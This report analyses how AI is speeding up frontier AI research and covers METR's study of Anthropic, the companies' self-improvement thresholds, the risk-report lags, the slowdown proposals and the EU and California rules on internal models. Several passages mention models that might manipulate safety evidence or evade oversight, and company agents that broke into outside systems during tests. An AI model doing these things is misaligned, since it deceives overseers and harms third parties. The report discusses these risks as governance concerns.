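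During the eleven weeks of METR's study, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 followed four days after METR published its findings. Because METR was measuring a trend across many models, these releases matter less than they would if it had been deciding whether one model was safe to release. But if Anthropic's models do improve at twice the old rate, they gain as much in eleven weeks as they used to in twenty-two, so a report that takes that long is more out of date when it is published.

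Outsiders can work faster on narrower questions. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun before the model was released. A larger team might also have finished the full assessment sooner, though interviewing employees and interpreting ambiguous evidence are hard to speed up. An assessor who needs access to employees can't start until the company grants it, and can't finish before the next release unless the company waits.

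## Rules that depend on the speed of development

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted rules that call for stronger precautions once AI speeds up their research enough. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached that point. Under its policy, the company then has to do more monitoring, security work and outside review, but it doesn't have to slow down.

### Anthropic's threshold

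Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to meet four conditions:

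- Overall capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
- Anthropic either observes this doubling or expects it.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
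- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which normally takes three years. Cotra's formula gives the same answer when methods account for half of progress.

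Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress. The company ruled out that reading in April. In July it excluded cases where progress is much faster than it would be without AI, but the overall rate is steady or falling.

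The July change made the threshold harder to cross, and took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. Anthropic had a good reason, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate isn't that. But a company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it while deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's board has to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

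### What Anthropic has to do after crossing it

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will run ambitious security projects and test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal activity. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. It will describe the results in regular risk reports, which at least one independent reviewer will assess.

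Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team or its own chief executive couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals. By then AI may be doing much of the research behind the safety argument, so the developer should consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. This is already a practical concern, since Claude reviewed the company's assessment of misalignment for Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

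Anthropic's policy was stricter before February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would have had to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge and now promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, with a model at or near the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic can't yet match them.

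Neither situation seems likely to apply soon. Several companies' models are so close in capability that clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to get, and strong evidence about every competitor's safety would be even harder. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

The obligation to get an outside review also has a gap. It applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic says it crossed the threshold because of what it expects from future models, so on a strict reading it may not have a highly capable model yet. Anthropic's broader plan for this threshold includes external review, so it would be hard to justify skipping the review on these grounds.

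### How the answer changed

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned share sale. Together with the company's other documents, they show how its position changed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | In its risk report, Anthropic puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In its first prospectus, it warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
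| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its finding that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the whole company. Anthropic based the statement about the company on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

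Only 15 days passed between the first prospectus and the final determination. Anthropic's models can't have changed much in that time, so the company had probably reinterpreted its existing data or revised its forecasts. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

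METR's central guesses suggest that this was slightly too early. METR estimates that progress is 2 times as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons. This shortfall is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. It may still explain why Anthropic relied on its expectations, because a further increase of only 18% would close it.

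If Anthropic applied its own definition, it must also think that progress is likely to accelerate further. The public evidence for this is weak because Anthropic redacted the stronger evidence that METR saw.

In the 2 November filing, Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). It was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

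### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

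The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. One applies when AI has sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and the other when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. An earlier version gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September 2025 version gives no number.

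| Company | Speed that crosses the threshold | Evidence that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times the rate without much AI help | Observed or expected | More security, monitoring and outside review |
| OpenAI (Critical) | 5 times the 2024 rate | Kept up for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially above the historical rate | Already happened | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

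Anthropic's threshold is therefore the easiest to cross, but crossing OpenAI's has the most serious consequence. At 5 times the 2024 rate, OpenAI would make ten weeks' worth of progress in two weeks, and after several months it could be more than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, might provide an earlier warning. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

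The thresholds are also hard to compare because each company uses its own baseline. The same rate of progress could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### A rate that only the company can measure

A company can't measure a change in its rate of progress on the day it happens. Anthropic's capability index used to rise by about 15 points a year. If that rate doubled, models would be less than 4 points ahead of the old trend after three months and 7.5 after six. A one-off jump of 5 points would look the same as a doubling for the first four months or so. The company would need results from several more models to tell the two apart, and by then those models would already have helped to build their successors.

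Counting expected progress solves part of this problem, because Anthropic can act before the scores confirm the trend. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic's forecasts for future models are on METR's list of the evidence METR couldn't share. The prospectus also doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

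Publication adds to the delay. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, and each one can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model just after a report's cut-off date, about seven months could therefore pass before a published report covers it. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the company makes that decision itself.

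The reports do reveal things that outsiders wouldn't otherwise know. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release, and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's control over the evidence doesn't always lead to redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. However, they worked only from the internal version of the report and saw much less data than METR's team did in its study of research speed.

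The policy requires a full external reviewer to receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer also judges whether the public redactions are reasonable. This is a useful check, but readers still have to trust the reviewer about evidence they can't see.

Employees are another check, since at least 200 of them receive the complete report and all staff can report violations anonymously. Until July, the policy gave the complete report to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic could reduce the problem further by committing to publish the index score of every model, including unreleased ones, after a fixed delay. Publishing a score and a date would reveal little about how the company achieved the score.

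### Proposals to slow down

The companies' own rules leave each company to decide when to slow down, so several proposals would involve governments. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

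Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It proposed that companies and governments should have the option of a coordinated slowdown that everyone could verify, and said it would take part if its competitors verifiably did.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he set out a plan for legislation. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

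The wait would probably delay progress by less than its full length, since researchers could presumably keep using the older model. Suppose they make progress 1.7 times as fast with the older model as they would without AI, and would make it twice as fast with the new one. Over 90 days, the company would lose 90 × (2 − 1.7) = 27 days of progress at the rate without AI, which researchers could make up in about two weeks with the new model. If the new model would let them make progress 4 times as fast as without AI, the company would lose about 52 days of progress at the new pace. So the wait would delay progress only slightly while models improve gradually, but much more during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need the time.

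METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so it would also have fit within 90 days but not within 60. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start sooner.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". Anthropic released Claude models about every 26 days for much of 2026. If a company could avoid the wait by introducing many slightly better models, the rule would achieve very little. Measuring improvement since the last wait, instead of since the last model, would prevent this.

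### Objections

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators would be a much bigger burden for a company like Mirendil, with about 20 employees, than for Anthropic. But the wait would mostly affect companies with the strongest models. A law could answer much of this objection by exempting small developers until their models reach a set level of capability.

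Anthropic's commercial interests also give it a reason to want everyone to slow down together and a reason not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that using AI to build better AI is its core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

A slowdown by one company could give the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it dropped its pledge to stop training, and Mowshowitz concludes that evaluators inside the company are the only part of the pacing plan it would adopt alone. The argument is strongest for a long pause. A delay of a few weeks would rarely change which company leads, unless several are nearly level. No company will slow down if each one waits for proof that the others have done so first.

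Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued over the companies' public support for a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A wait required by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be following the law instead of an agreement with each other.

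Enforcement may be the hardest problem, particularly between countries. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses so much power that it is hard to hide. But Magic's budget of about $4 million would run 1,000 chips for about two months, and they would need only about a megawatt. That much computing would not produce a frontier model today, but the amount needed for any given level of capability keeps falling.

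Amodei's wait would be even harder to verify from outside. An inspector would have to know which model wrote a piece of research code, and an agent doing AI research uses the same kind of chips in the same way as an agent answering customers. Evaluators inside the company could check its internal logs. OpenAI's system for stopping runs already tracks its research models' jobs, so at least one company has such records. But an inspector would also need to know that the records covered all of the company's clusters.

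### What the law requires for models used inside a company

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must then test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not real-world testing. It also exempts models made solely for scientific research.

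The Act's introductory text adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exemption covers a model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model. The company could say that it is using the model for research, and a regulator could reply that the company couldn't make the product without it.

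The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, because companies that sign it agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This helps with models that a company eventually sells, but it helps less with a model like Model 2.

The research exemption may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the companies' agents broke into outside systems, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). But an agent that attacks another company's computers is arguably acting in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended.

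California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The law has no general exemption for research.

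The law therefore requires developers to assess and report risks from internal use, but it does not require them to wait before using a model or to stop if progress doubles. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. There is no equivalent federal statute.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.
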